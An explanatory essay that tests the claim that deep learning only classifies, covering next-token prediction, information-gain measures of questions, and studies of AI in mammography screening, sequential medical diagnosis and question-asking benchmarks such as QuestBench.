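# Deep learning as classifier: whether current AI can synthesise and ask the right questions, and whether it needs a new paradigm

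## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Deep learning is the method behind nearly all of today's prominent AI systems. Engineers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) arranged in layers. They gradually change the parameters until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. The method took over the field after 2012, when one such network set a record at recognising objects in photographs. Critics have long complained that deep learning sorts things into categories and does little else. Many conclude that AI needs a new paradigm, a different basic method of building and training systems, before it can do the rest of what people do when they think.

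The claim has three parts, and any of them could be true without the others. The first is that deep learning is strong at classification, which means assigning an input to one of a fixed set of options, such as "cancer" or "no cancer" for a scan. The second is that it is weak at synthesis, which means producing a whole that meets many requirements at once, such as a proof, a program or a treatment plan. The third is that it is weak at question formulation, which covers deciding what information is missing, which question or test would supply it, and when to stop asking.

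### Where the claim comes from

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, made the first part of the claim most bluntly in *The Pitfalls of Deep Learning*, written in 2016 about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had just mastered the board game Go. Etzioni called deep learning "merely a tool for classifying items into categories" or for predicting numbers. According to *Deep Learning*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018), the technique excels when it has to map a wide range of signals onto a limited number of categories, when there is plenty of data, and when the test cases closely resemble the training cases. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years relied on this same strength.

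Marcus also conceded that a classifier's outputs can stand for almost anything, including words or places on a Go board, not just labels like "cat" and "dog".

Complaints about synthesis are older than deep learning's success. Marcus traces them to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who made similar criticisms of an earlier generation of neural networks in 1988. Language is nested, with small phrases combining into larger ones, but the networks of 2018 learned correlations among features that had no hierarchy. Marcus expected the same trouble in planning and in the control of movement. In 2017, François Chollet, who wrote the Keras programming library, offered a sharper test in *The limitations of deep learning*, on the Keras blog. He argued that a network given millions of product descriptions, along with the source code engineers wrote to satisfy them, still could not learn to turn a new description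 into a working codebase. That prediction has held up poorly, since language models now write software routinely.

Some sceptics of the same period described the gap as one between percepts and concepts. A percept is a cluster of inputs that resemble one another by some measure, such as all the images whose pixels nearly match a given stick figure. A concept such as "man" must stay the same when the raw data change. If the camera's resolution doubles, for example, the set of men should not change. General statements like "all men are mortal" need concepts, and nobody knew how to write an algorithm that forms them, so these sceptics expected general intelligence to require a conceptual breakthrough. That inference is weak because it assumes that people must understand how concepts work before a network can acquire any, and training a network does not obviously require that understanding.

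Etzioni again used AlphaGo as an example, this time of question formulation. People had specified the program's inputs and the categories it would choose among, and the program could not specify its own. Many real problems are "ill-structured", so someone has to do a good deal of analysis before there is anything to optimise. Marcus made a related point about Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning contests and gives every contestant the relevant files in advance. Children don't receive the relevant information in advance, and they also set themselves tasks, such as climbing through the gap in the back of a chair. Marcus thought that systems able to choose goals like this might bring rapid progress.

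Yoshua Bengio, one of deep learning's pioneers, came close to the same view. In an interview that Marcus quotes in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), an essay for Nautilus, Bengio wanted to extend deep learning to reasoning, causality and "exploring the world in order to learn and acquire information". In *The agent perspective* (2020), in the magazine Plus, Bengio argued that true AI needs the ability babies are born with to act on the world, watch what happens and adapt. Marcus welcomed the 2018 remark as a change of tone, but both wanted to build on deep learning. Marcus wanted to combine it with older methods and denied wanting to replace it.

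### How a classifier writes text

The usual introduction to deep learning is a network that classifies handwritten digits. Its input is the brightness of each pixel, and its output is ten probabilities, one for each digit. Each training image is labelled with the correct digit. After each batch of images, back-propagation calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the training program slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have made the correct label more probable. After enough rounds, the network also classifies new images well, provided they resemble the training images.

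An experiment that Marcus ran in 1997 shows how much that proviso matters. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers as examples. The networks copied new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, returning 14, for example, when given 15. Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so the training examples never included a case in which the last output should be 1. A person sees almost at once that the rule is to copy the input, but the networks had learned a mapping that worked only for numbers like those in their examples.

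A large language model (LLM) is a neural network whose basic training is to predict the next piece of text. These pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, show how the usual procedure for choosing tokens works on a toy text, "abcababc". The most frequent pair of neighbours is "ab", so the procedure replaces it with a new symbol, d, and the text becomes "dcddc". The most frequent pair is now "dc", and replacing it with e gives "ede". Run on a large collection of English text, the same procedure yields a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, in which most common words are single tokens.

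Predicting the next token is a classification problem with a very long list of categories. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) states that a model of this kind must be a probabilistic classifier that spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary. Nobody has to label the data by hand, because the text already contains the token that came next. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes two activities that are both called next-token prediction. In training, the model receives the true text up to some point, and the program scores its prediction of the next true token. In use, the software picks a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

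Repeated classification gives a probability for a whole passage by way of the chain rule:

P(x1, x2, …, xT) = P(x1) × P(x2 | x1) × … × P(xT | x1, …, xT−1)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the earlier ones. Suppose someone asks about tomorrow's weather and a model gives "It" a probability of 0.9 as the first token of the reply, "will" 0.8 after "It", and "rain" 0.5 after "It will". The probability of "It will rain" is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The rule is an identity that holds for any probability distribution over sequences, so next-token probabilities can exactly express any dependence between words, even between the first word of an essay and the last.

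Picking the best token at each step may still not produce the best whole. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an example with a vocabulary of A, B, C and an end marker. Taking the most probable token every time produces A, B, C and the end marker, with a total probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048. Taking the second most probable token at the second step produces A, C, B and the end marker, and because this choice raises the probabilities of later tokens, the total is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.054. Checking every possible sequence is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10^40 sequences of length ten. Getting from good local choices to a good whole is therefore difficult, but the difficulty lies in search and learning, and the classifier format does not make it insoluble.

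Eran Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved a strong version of this. For any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a set of worked examples, with the intermediate steps written out, that can train even a linear next-token predictor to approximate the function. A linear predictor scores each possible token by multiplying its inputs by weights and adding the results, then picks the token with the highest score.

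The XOR function is a small example of this mechanism. It gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, x1 and x2, is 1, and no linear predictor can compute it in a single step. A linear predictor can compute it in two steps, each a linear classification, if it writes down an intermediate token, a. It first writes a = 1 if x1 + x2 is greater than 1.5, and a = 0 otherwise. It then outputs 1 if x1 + x2 − 2a is greater than 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

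Malach's result requires training data that spell out the intermediate steps. If a learner sees only inputs and final answers, no algorithm can efficiently learn every such function. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens the length complexity of a problem and acknowledges that providing them is often impractical. In a practical trial, a fairly plain network with 775 million parameters, trained on worked steps, learned to multiply two four-digit numbers about as well as a more elaborate system with seven billion parameters. *Position* (2025) restates the theorem and conjectures that written-out reasoning helps LLMs by breaking a hard problem into sub-problems that each depend on only a few inputs. These results refute the argument that a system cannot synthesise because each of its steps is a classification, but they don't establish that any particular LLM has learned to synthesise.

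A more serious argument is that errors accumulate. Yann LeCun, another of deep learning's pioneers, reasoned in 2023 that if each token has an independent chance e of being wrong, a text of n tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of 1%, a passage of 100 tokens is entirely right only about 37% of the time, and the probability falls towards zero as passages get longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) replies that tokens do not all have the same error rate. In the measurements it collects, only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. The paper gives these key tokens their own error rate and lets the error rate of the rest fall towards zero as context builds up.

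The arithmetic supports Arbuzov and colleagues less than it might seem to. Suppose that nine tokens in a 100-token passage are key and the others never fail. With a 1% error rate on the key tokens, the passage is right 91% of the time. But key tokens are the hard ones, and at a 10% error rate the figure falls to 39%, barely better than LeCun's. If key tokens remain 9% of the text as it grows, the chance of a correct output still decays exponentially. To avoid this, Arbuzov and colleagues also hypothesise that the number of key decisions grows more slowly than the text. They have several kinds of supporting evidence for this but no direct measurement.

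*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) defends the pessimistic side, arguing that every token after a wrong one depends on corrupted text. The analysis compares the output with a reference text of equal length and assumes that later tokens can never reduce the difference between them. This approach suits tasks where the output must match a reference token by token, but it suits mathematics much less well, because a model can write that its third line was wrong, redo it and reach the right answer without deleting the mistake.

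There is also some direct evidence that next-token predictors take account of what comes later. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* examined the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the second had to rhyme with that and make sense. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported that the researchers found activity corresponding to possible rhymes, including "rabbit", at the break between the lines, before the model had produced any of the second. They had expected it to work word by word without much forethought. The same research found that some internal activity was common to equivalent sentences in different languages, which is at least a little like a concept that survives a change in the raw data. A couplet is a very small whole, with two requirements where a codebase may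 have thousands, but the network had learned to represent a word it would need several tokens later even though its training objective covered one token at a time.

### What a question is worth

Question formulation needs a measure too, and information theory supplies one. The entropy of a set of possibilities is a number for how uncertain one is among them, in bits:

H = −Σ p log2 p

where p is the probability of each possibility and the sum runs over all of them. For eight equally likely candidates the entropy is log2 8 = 3 bits. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before asking it minus the average entropy afterwards, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

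If a machine has one of eight equally likely faults, there are 3 bits of uncertainty about which it is. A yes/no test that separates four of the faults from the other four always leaves four candidates, or 2 bits. It therefore gains 1 bit, the most any yes/no question can gain on average. A test for one particular fault has a one in eight chance of finding it and leaving no uncertainty, but otherwise leaves seven candidates, or about 2.81 bits. That averages about 2.46 bits left over, a gain of about 0.54. Halving the candidates each time always identifies the fault in three tests, while checking the faults one by one takes about 4.4 on average.

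Which test has the highest expected gain depends on what the person asking needs to find out. Suppose that seven of the eight faults call for the same repair and only one calls for a different repair. The test for that one fault always determines which repair is needed, while the four-against-four test does so only half the time. Computed over repairs instead of faults, the gains are 0.54 bits for the narrow test and about 0.14 for the even split, so the order reverses. It also follows that testing should stop when no remaining answer could change the repair, even if further tests would give more information about the fault.

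In both versions somebody has already listed the faults and the tests. Choosing the best test from a list is a choice among fixed options, and a good classifier could learn to make it. Etzioni's complaint about AlphaGo concerned the earlier stage, before there is a list. He also borrowed a line from the AI pioneer Allen Newell, who had said in another context that you cannot play twenty questions with nature and win. Twenty well-chosen yes/no questions can separate about a million candidates, but the difficulty in studying nature is that nobody supplies the candidates in advance.

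The argument about synthesis also applies to questions. A question is a sequence of tokens, so a language model can write one, but that doesn't settle whether it will do so at the right moment. Next-token training rewards a question for matching the training text at that point, whether or not the answer was useful. Rewarding questions for what they lead to requires a different training signal, one that depends on asking, getting an answer and using it. This is close to what Bengio meant by exploration, and it raises the issue of how much present methods would have to change to provide such a signal.

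### Four levels of change

People use "a new paradigm" for changes of very different sizes. It helps to separate four:

1. The same recipe made larger, with more parameters, data or computing power.
2. The same kind of network with a new training signal, more time to reason before it answers, or a new harness, meaning the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions.
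3. A new objective or architecture within deep learning.
4. A method that does not rest mainly on deep learning.

The case for level 1 goes back to 2020, when Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI found that language models improved in a regular way as they grew and received more data. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), also published in Nautilus, Marcus objected that the models had improved this regularly at predicting words, which is not the same as comprehension. He added that such regularities are observations and may stop holding.

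Changes at level 2 can be easy to make and still have large effects. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a method in which a model solves a problem several times and the most common answer is taken. This raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points without retraining. Another method lets the model explore a branching tree of partial solutions. It raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4 from 4% to 74% on a puzzle in which the player must make 24 from four numbers. The network was unchanged, so a test of GPT-4 without the tree would have badly understated what it could do. Taking the most common answer helps when the errors differ from one attempt to the next, but not when the model lacks a fact and makes the same mistake every time.

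At level 3, Baptista and colleagues describe two kinds of alternative to the transformer, the dominant design, which uses a mechanism called attention to relate each token to the others. State-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a running summary of the text, so computation grows in proportion to the text's length rather than its square. Diffusion language models start from noise and refine a whole block of text at once instead of generating it from left to right. In January 2026, Baptista and colleagues judged that these diffusion models could compete with systems on the scale of GPT-2, a 2019 model, but not yet with recent commercial ones. Either design would be a real change for an engineer, but it would still be a neural network that learns from examples by gradual adjustment.

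Marcus's favourite example for level 4 was NetHack, a 1987 game that generates a new dungeon for every match. In a contest at the end of 2021, a program that used only explicit rules and symbols beat the best deep-learning entries by a score of three to one. This result covers only one game in 2021, and learning methods have changed a great deal since.

The boundaries are not always clear. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a type of tree search that dates from the 1950s. Marcus counts it as a hybrid, and therefore as support for going beyond deep learning, but one could equally treat the search as part of the harness, which would make AlphaGo a level 2 system. An LLM that writes and runs a short program to get an answer is ambiguous in the same way, because the program manipulates symbols as Marcus recommends, but a neural network wrote it.

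People who disagree about whether AI needs a new paradigm are often answering different questions. Bengio, in *Yoshua Bengio wants neural nets that reason*, says that scaling up alone will not close the gap with humans, which rules out only level 1. Some of the sceptics who were waiting for a conceptual breakthrough meant something on the scale of back-propagation, and would have counted most new architectures as minor advances. Hinton told an interviewer in 2017 that he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation itself, which suggests at least level 3, while Chollet's later programme of searching for programs moves towards level 4. If a new training signal taught an ordinary transformer to ask good questions, that would be strong evidence against the view that the architecture can't do so, but it would not contradict Bengio's remark about scaling.

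## Medical diagnosis, from reading scans to choosing tests

Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years, or ten at most. Marcus replied in Nautilus in 2022 that AI had not replaced a single radiologist. He also objected that the systems worked mostly or entirely from images and made little or no use of the text describing a patient's history.

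Radiologists are now in short supply. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10% in ten years, that their average salary had reached $571,000, and that employers were advertising 7,469 posts in May 2026. Over the same period, AI has spread through the field. By early 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine.

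Hinton now says he was "way early". He gave two reasons in a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). Cheaper and faster reading led hospitals to do more scans, not to employ fewer radiologists. He had also based his picture of the profession on one former student, who didn't particularly like people and had found a job in which he only interpreted scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, according to Business Today's *AI job losses or new opportunities?* (2026). Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes in the US, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Demand for more scans, radiologists' other work and this payment rule could each keep radiologists employed however well a network reads images, so the job figures are weak evidence about the technical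 half of the forecast.

### Reading an image

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening tests the technical half more directly. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in The Lancet, reports the full results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms, which are breast X-rays. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system read the images first. It sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas for them (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, 2026).

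Screening with AI found 338 of the 420 cancers in its group (80.5%), while screening without it found 262 of 355 (73.8%). The missed cancers were those that doctors diagnosed later, before the next round or within two years. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so AI did not raise the rate of false alarms. An earlier analysis of the same trial found that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

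The rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings was 12% lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. But the trial's main aim was to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse than standard reading, and it narrowly met that aim.

The two groups were almost the same size, so their raw counts can be compared directly. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers turned up afterwards. Most of the additional cancers therefore probably would not otherwise have come to light within two years. Finding them early may still have helped the women, but the follow-up was too short to tell.

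Reading a mammogram is classification, because the image already exists when the system starts work and the options are fixed in advance. The AI system rates the risk and marks suspicious areas, and the radiologist decides whether to recall the woman. The screening programme has already decided whom to X-ray and how often, and if something looks wrong, a doctor still has to choose the next test. The trial is strong evidence for the first part of the critics' claim, that deep learning classifies well. However, it covered only one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and it tested radiologists working with AI, not AI on its own.

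Even when an AI tool outperforms radiologists, there is a good reason to keep both. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave Knowable Magazine the hypothetical example of a tool that finds 95% of the nodules in lung scans while radiologists find 90%. He expects the radiologists to catch some of the nodules the tool misses. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 0.5% of the nodules. But somebody has to settle their disagreements, and one study found that even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when the AI gave them a wrong prediction.

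### Choosing questions and tests

A doctor seeing a new patient has to gather information before there is a complete case to classify. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for this process, built at Microsoft AI from 304 consecutive cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published as diagnostic challenges between 2017 and 2025. The person or program making the diagnosis starts with only a two- or three-sentence summary, and can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis.

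A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file and releases a finding only in response to a specific request, so the agent has to name a test rather than order "blood work". It does not interpret results. In early trials the Gatekeeper returned "Not Available" when the published case did not mention a test, but this revealed which lines of enquiry the original doctors had not followed. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent realistic results that fit the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its answers and flagged eight as possible problems, but concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

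Every request also has a price. A run of consecutive questions counts as one doctor's visit and costs $300, and the visit ends when the agent orders a test. Software matches each test to a standard billing code and looks up its price in a large US health system's 2023 price list. Without prices, the best strategy would be to order everything, because expected information gain is never negative. Another language model then compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if treatment would be largely the same.

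Nori and colleagues also built a system called the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which a single language model plays a panel of five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, with probabilities, and updates it after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best separate those diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
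- Dr. Stewardship proposes cheaper tests that would give the same information, and vetoes expensive ones that would probably reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After the roles debate, the system asks questions, orders tests or gives a diagnosis. This is a level 2 change, as defined earlier, because it adds a harness without changing the network.

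The table gives the main results. GPT-4o and o3 are OpenAI models, and o3 reasons at length before it answers.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, unaided | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, unaided | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, low-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

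The fourfold gap in accuracy compares AI with generalists working from memory on rare diseases, so it does not measure the gap between AI and medicine as a whole. The 21 physicians had a median of 12 years' experience, but all were generalists, and the journal picks its cases partly for their difficulty. Nori and colleagues told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or any other outside source, mainly because the published answers are online. In practice, a general practitioner facing such a case would look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. The physicians also worked only on the 56 most recent cases, while the models' figures cover all 304, although the models tended to do better on those 56.

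The test also contains no healthy patients, so it doesn't penalise an agent that always finds a serious disease. By contrast, false alarms were one of the main things the Swedish trial measured.

Comparing o3 alone with o3 in the low-cost version of MAI-DxO is more useful for assessing question formulation. Accuracy was almost the same, but MAI-DxO cost about 70% less. In the cases that Nori and colleagues inspected, o3 alone tended to stick to its first hypothesis. It ordered tests that were reasonable for that hypothesis, but not the ones that would reduce uncertainty most for the money. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. o3 alone suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO's panel considered poisons available in a hospital from the first round and asked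 about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed it, for a total cost of $795.

MAI-DxO also spent less when it had to make requests one at a time, averaging $3,991 per case on the 56 recent cases, against $5,084 when it could bundle several requests into one turn. This is presumably because an early result can make a later test unnecessary. Its accuracy was 83.9% either way.

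These results go against the view that a neural network trained to predict text can't choose good tests, because MAI-DxO used the same o3 network. They also partly support the critics, because o3 chose expensive tests on its own, and people worked out that the system should argue against the leading diagnosis and keep track of costs.

### One case, from first question to diagnosis

Nori and colleagues ran MAI-DxO on a case the day it was published, June 26, 2025, so the model could not have memorised the answer from the article. They published the full transcript. The opening summary described a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. It also included the doctors' finding of thickened soft tissue at the back of her abdomen, in the middle of her chest, and around her heart and blood vessels.

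The system began with five broad questions about her symptoms, their timing, her medicines and any past procedures. According to the answers, she had had two months of worsening breathlessness, a dry cough and swollen legs, along with a dry mouth, thirst and heavy urination. Her medicines included desmopressin, which she had started eight days earlier.

Dry mouth can be a sign of autoimmune disease, and the next five questions followed up on that possibility. They covered dry eyes, painful joints, rashes, her surroundings, her habits and her family. She had long-standing rheumatoid arthritis and her son had lupus, but little else pointed to a new autoimmune disease.

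The system's third round of questions was more pointed. It asked how much urine she passed and why a doctor had prescribed desmopressin, and learned that specialists had confirmed central diabetes insipidus, a shortage of the hormone that limits urine production. It also asked whether she had had any recent scans, and so learned, without ordering a new scan, that she had thickened tissue around both kidneys and along the aorta, the body's main artery.

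It ordered tests only at this point. The leading diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that can cause swelling and scarring in many organs. Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare condition in which immune cells called histiocytes build up in the tissues, was second, and lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, was third. The "decisive test" was the level of the antibody IgG4 in her blood, because it was cheap and a high level would strongly support the first diagnosis. Dr. Challenger noted that bone involvement would favour Erdheim-Chester, but that the blood test was quicker.

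The IgG4 level was 62 milligrams per decilitre, within the normal range of 4 to 86. The system moved Erdheim-Chester disease to the top of its list and IgG4-related disease to the bottom. It then ordered a biopsy of the tissue near the kidneys, X-rays of the leg bones, and a test of the biopsied tissue for a mutation in the BRAF gene. The biopsy contained the expected histiocytes, the X-rays showed the typical symmetrical hardening of the bones, and the mutation was present. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed Erdheim-Chester disease, and it kept that diagnosis after a prompt from the harness to confirm it or order more tests.

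The question about desmopressin is the best evidence of adaptive questioning in the transcript, since it depended on a detail in an earlier answer that nobody had pointed out. But the opening summary had helped somewhat, because the thickened tissue had already led doctors to look for an unusual disease. The Gatekeeper, which had access to the final diagnosis, also invented several of the results that confirmed it, including the IgG4 level, the biopsy findings and the X-rays. Invented results can be consistent with the case and still be tidier than a real patient's.

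### Consultations with actors and patients

A real patient may also be vague or leave something out. Google has studied this problem with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a language-model system that interviews patients. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) compared it with 20 primary care physicians. Twenty trained actors played patients and consulted AMIE and the physicians by text, without knowing which was which. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), the actors could also send skin photographs, laboratory results and heart tracings. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), AMIE took the history but left medical advice to a supervising physician.

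AMIE generally matched or beat the physicians in these simulations, but the physicians had to type to strangers, which is not how they normally work. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) moved the comparison to video. The actors rated AMIE higher than the physicians at assessing their condition (0.91 against 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1). The ratings for politeness and listening did not differ significantly. However, an actor can't easily judge whether a doctor left out an important question.

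*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports the first prospective study of AMIE with real patients, run at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. The 100 adults in the study chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one for safety reasons. The patients' own doctors received the transcript, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. AMIE ran on Google's Gemini 2.5, with no special medical training. Software around the model kept a running patient summary, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information, and generated questions from them.

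Eight weeks later, a panel reviewed the medical records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments and decided on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's list included that diagnosis in 90% of cases, with the diagnosis in the top three in 75% and in first place in 56%. Other physicians, who did not know which diagnoses and plans were AMIE's, found no significant difference in diagnostic quality between AMIE and the patients' doctors, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

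The doctors had an advantage in the comparison because they could examine the patient, consult the records and read AMIE's transcript. But reading AMIE's list of diagnoses may have inclined them to agree with it, which would have made AMIE look more accurate, since no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases. The clinic also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and the study had no control group of patients who didn't use AMIE. The study mainly tested whether AMIE was safe and feasible to use, and found that it was.

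Brodeur and colleagues also used AMIE's internal notes to track its list of diagnoses from turn to turn, which provides the most direct evidence on its questioning. The list was often accurate very early. Further questions improved it in the 55 conversations that ended with the right diagnosis ranked first, but in the others it was about as accurate at the end as at the start. Yet AMIE's confidence rose in both groups, and the entropy of its probabilities fell by a similar amount in each.

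Splitting conversations by how they ended exaggerates the contrast, and some of the failures were probably cases where no question could have replaced a laboratory test. But the confidence result shows a weakness in measuring questions by information gain. If a system's probabilities are poor, its uncertainty can fall steadily while it settles on the wrong disease. Brodeur and colleagues point out that physicians' confidence is also unrelated to their accuracy.

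### Right answers after poor questions

A system can also ask poor questions and still get the diagnosis right. *MediQ* (2024) introduced a test that gives a model part of a patient's information and lets it ask for the rest. GPT-4 and Llama-3, leading models at the time, struggled to gather what they needed. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify a problem with using the test's final score to measure questioning, because a model with 30 billion parameters answered roughly 60–70% of cases correctly from the initial partial information alone.

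Suppose one model diagnoses 65% of cases correctly before asking any questions and 72% afterwards, while another goes from 40% to 68%. The first model has the higher final accuracy, but its questions added only 7 percentage points, compared with 28 for the second. Without the starting scores, we can't separate a model's medical knowledge from its skill at gathering information.

The Microsoft benchmark is less open to this problem because its cases are harder and it has no list of answers to pick from. Unaided models that ordered few tests scored 30–50%, while those that ordered many scored 70–79%. That suggests the tests mattered, but the models that ordered more were also stronger, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tests from the models' ability either.

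Some newer studies isolate the decision to stop gathering evidence and answer. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) split 1,035 cases into pieces and gave them to models over several turns, so the models didn't have to choose questions. They still tended to answer too soon. When the researchers waited until later turns to ask for a diagnosis, accuracy at the first committed answer improved by up to 62.6%. This suggests the models could often use the evidence well enough if they were kept from answering before they had it.

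*MedRoundsQA* (2026) tested fifteen language models on the same cases, presented both as complete records and as simulated consultations. Accuracy was much lower in the consultations and stopped improving after about 6 to 12 turns, even though the models kept asking relevant questions. They often stopped early, hedged instead of committing to a diagnosis, or missed findings that distinguish similar diseases. Accuracy also varied with the simulated patient's education and fluency. Resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) were nearly twice as accurate in matched simulations and needed fewer turns.

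This is almost the reverse of the Microsoft result, where the physicians got only a fifth of the cases right. The results probably differ because the tests require different skills. Knowledge of rare diseases helps with the journal cases, and the Gatekeeper answers well-aimed requests in precise clinical language. *MedRoundsQA* started from exam cases, which are usually easier to recognise once the facts are known, and the hard part was getting those facts from a patient. A model with vast medical knowledge but mediocre interviewing skills would do well on the first test and badly on the second.

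To measure the interviewing separately, Huang and colleagues propose "final sufficiency", which records whether the facts a model has obtained are enough to determine the answer, whatever answer it then gives. To calculate it, the examiner must know exactly which facts would settle the case. This is rarely possible with real patients, so Huang and colleagues built their medical problems from the decision trees in clinical guidelines, where the order of the questions also matters, and took most of their other problems from logic, arithmetic and models of gene regulation.

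## Logic and arithmetic problems with a missing fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) used puzzles to test question formulation separately from other skills. It took problems in arithmetic, logic and planning, removed a necessary fact from each, and gave language models a list of possible questions. The models only had to pick a question whose answer would make the problem solvable. They didn't need to know any medicine, keep up a conversation or use the reply.

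### One missing fact

Li and colleagues treat every problem as a constraint satisfaction problem, which has five parts. The variables are the quantities or statements in the problem, and each has a domain, the set of values it can take. The constraints are rules that link the variables. The assignments are the values already known, and the target is the variable that the user wants to find. A problem is underspecified if the constraints and known values leave more than one possible value for the target. A sufficient set is a group of unknown variables whose values, whatever they are, would determine the target.

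In the smallest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has left. If x0 is the number she started with, x1 the number she ate and y the number left, the one constraint is y = x0 − x1. The one known value is x1 = 1, so y = x0 − 1, and the smallest sufficient set is x0 alone. Asking for x1 would waste the question because the problem already gives it, and answering without asking would mean making up a number.

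The egg problem is unambiguous. An ambiguous request has more than one reading, and people can reasonably disagree about what to ask. Li and colleagues left out ambiguous requests so that every problem would have objectively right and wrong questions.

They also calculated how long blind guessing would take. If a problem has N variables, of which s would each be enough to settle the target, someone who guesses at random without repeating a guess needs on average

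(N + 1) / (s + 1)

guesses to find a right one. The paper leaves the derivation as an exercise, but it is short. Put the N variables in random order. The s right ones divide the N − s wrong ones into s + 1 runs, some of them possibly empty, and by symmetry every run has the same average length, (N − s)/(s + 1). The first right variable comes immediately after the first run, so its average position is (N − s)/(s + 1) + 1, which simplifies to the formula. The egg problem has three variables and one right choice, so it takes 4/2 = 2 guesses. With 38 variables and one right choice, it would take 19.5.

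The benchmark has four families of problems:

- Logic problems give rules about an imaginary person called Alice and ask whether she has some property. Suppose that Alice is jittery, that she is pleasant if she is both jittery and worried, and that she is worried if she is pleasant. To find out whether she is pleasant, ask whether she is worried. A yes makes her pleasant by one rule, and a no excludes it by the other. The real problems average 38 variables and 48 rules.
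- Planning problems involve blocks on a table, with only some of their positions known. The target is the shortest series of moves that produces a required arrangement, and the right question might be whether block d is on block b. Sometimes the unknown positions make no difference, and the right choice is "No questions needed".
- Arithmetic word problems come from a set of school mathematics exercises, with one necessary number removed.
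- Arithmetic equation problems present exercises of the same kind as equations.

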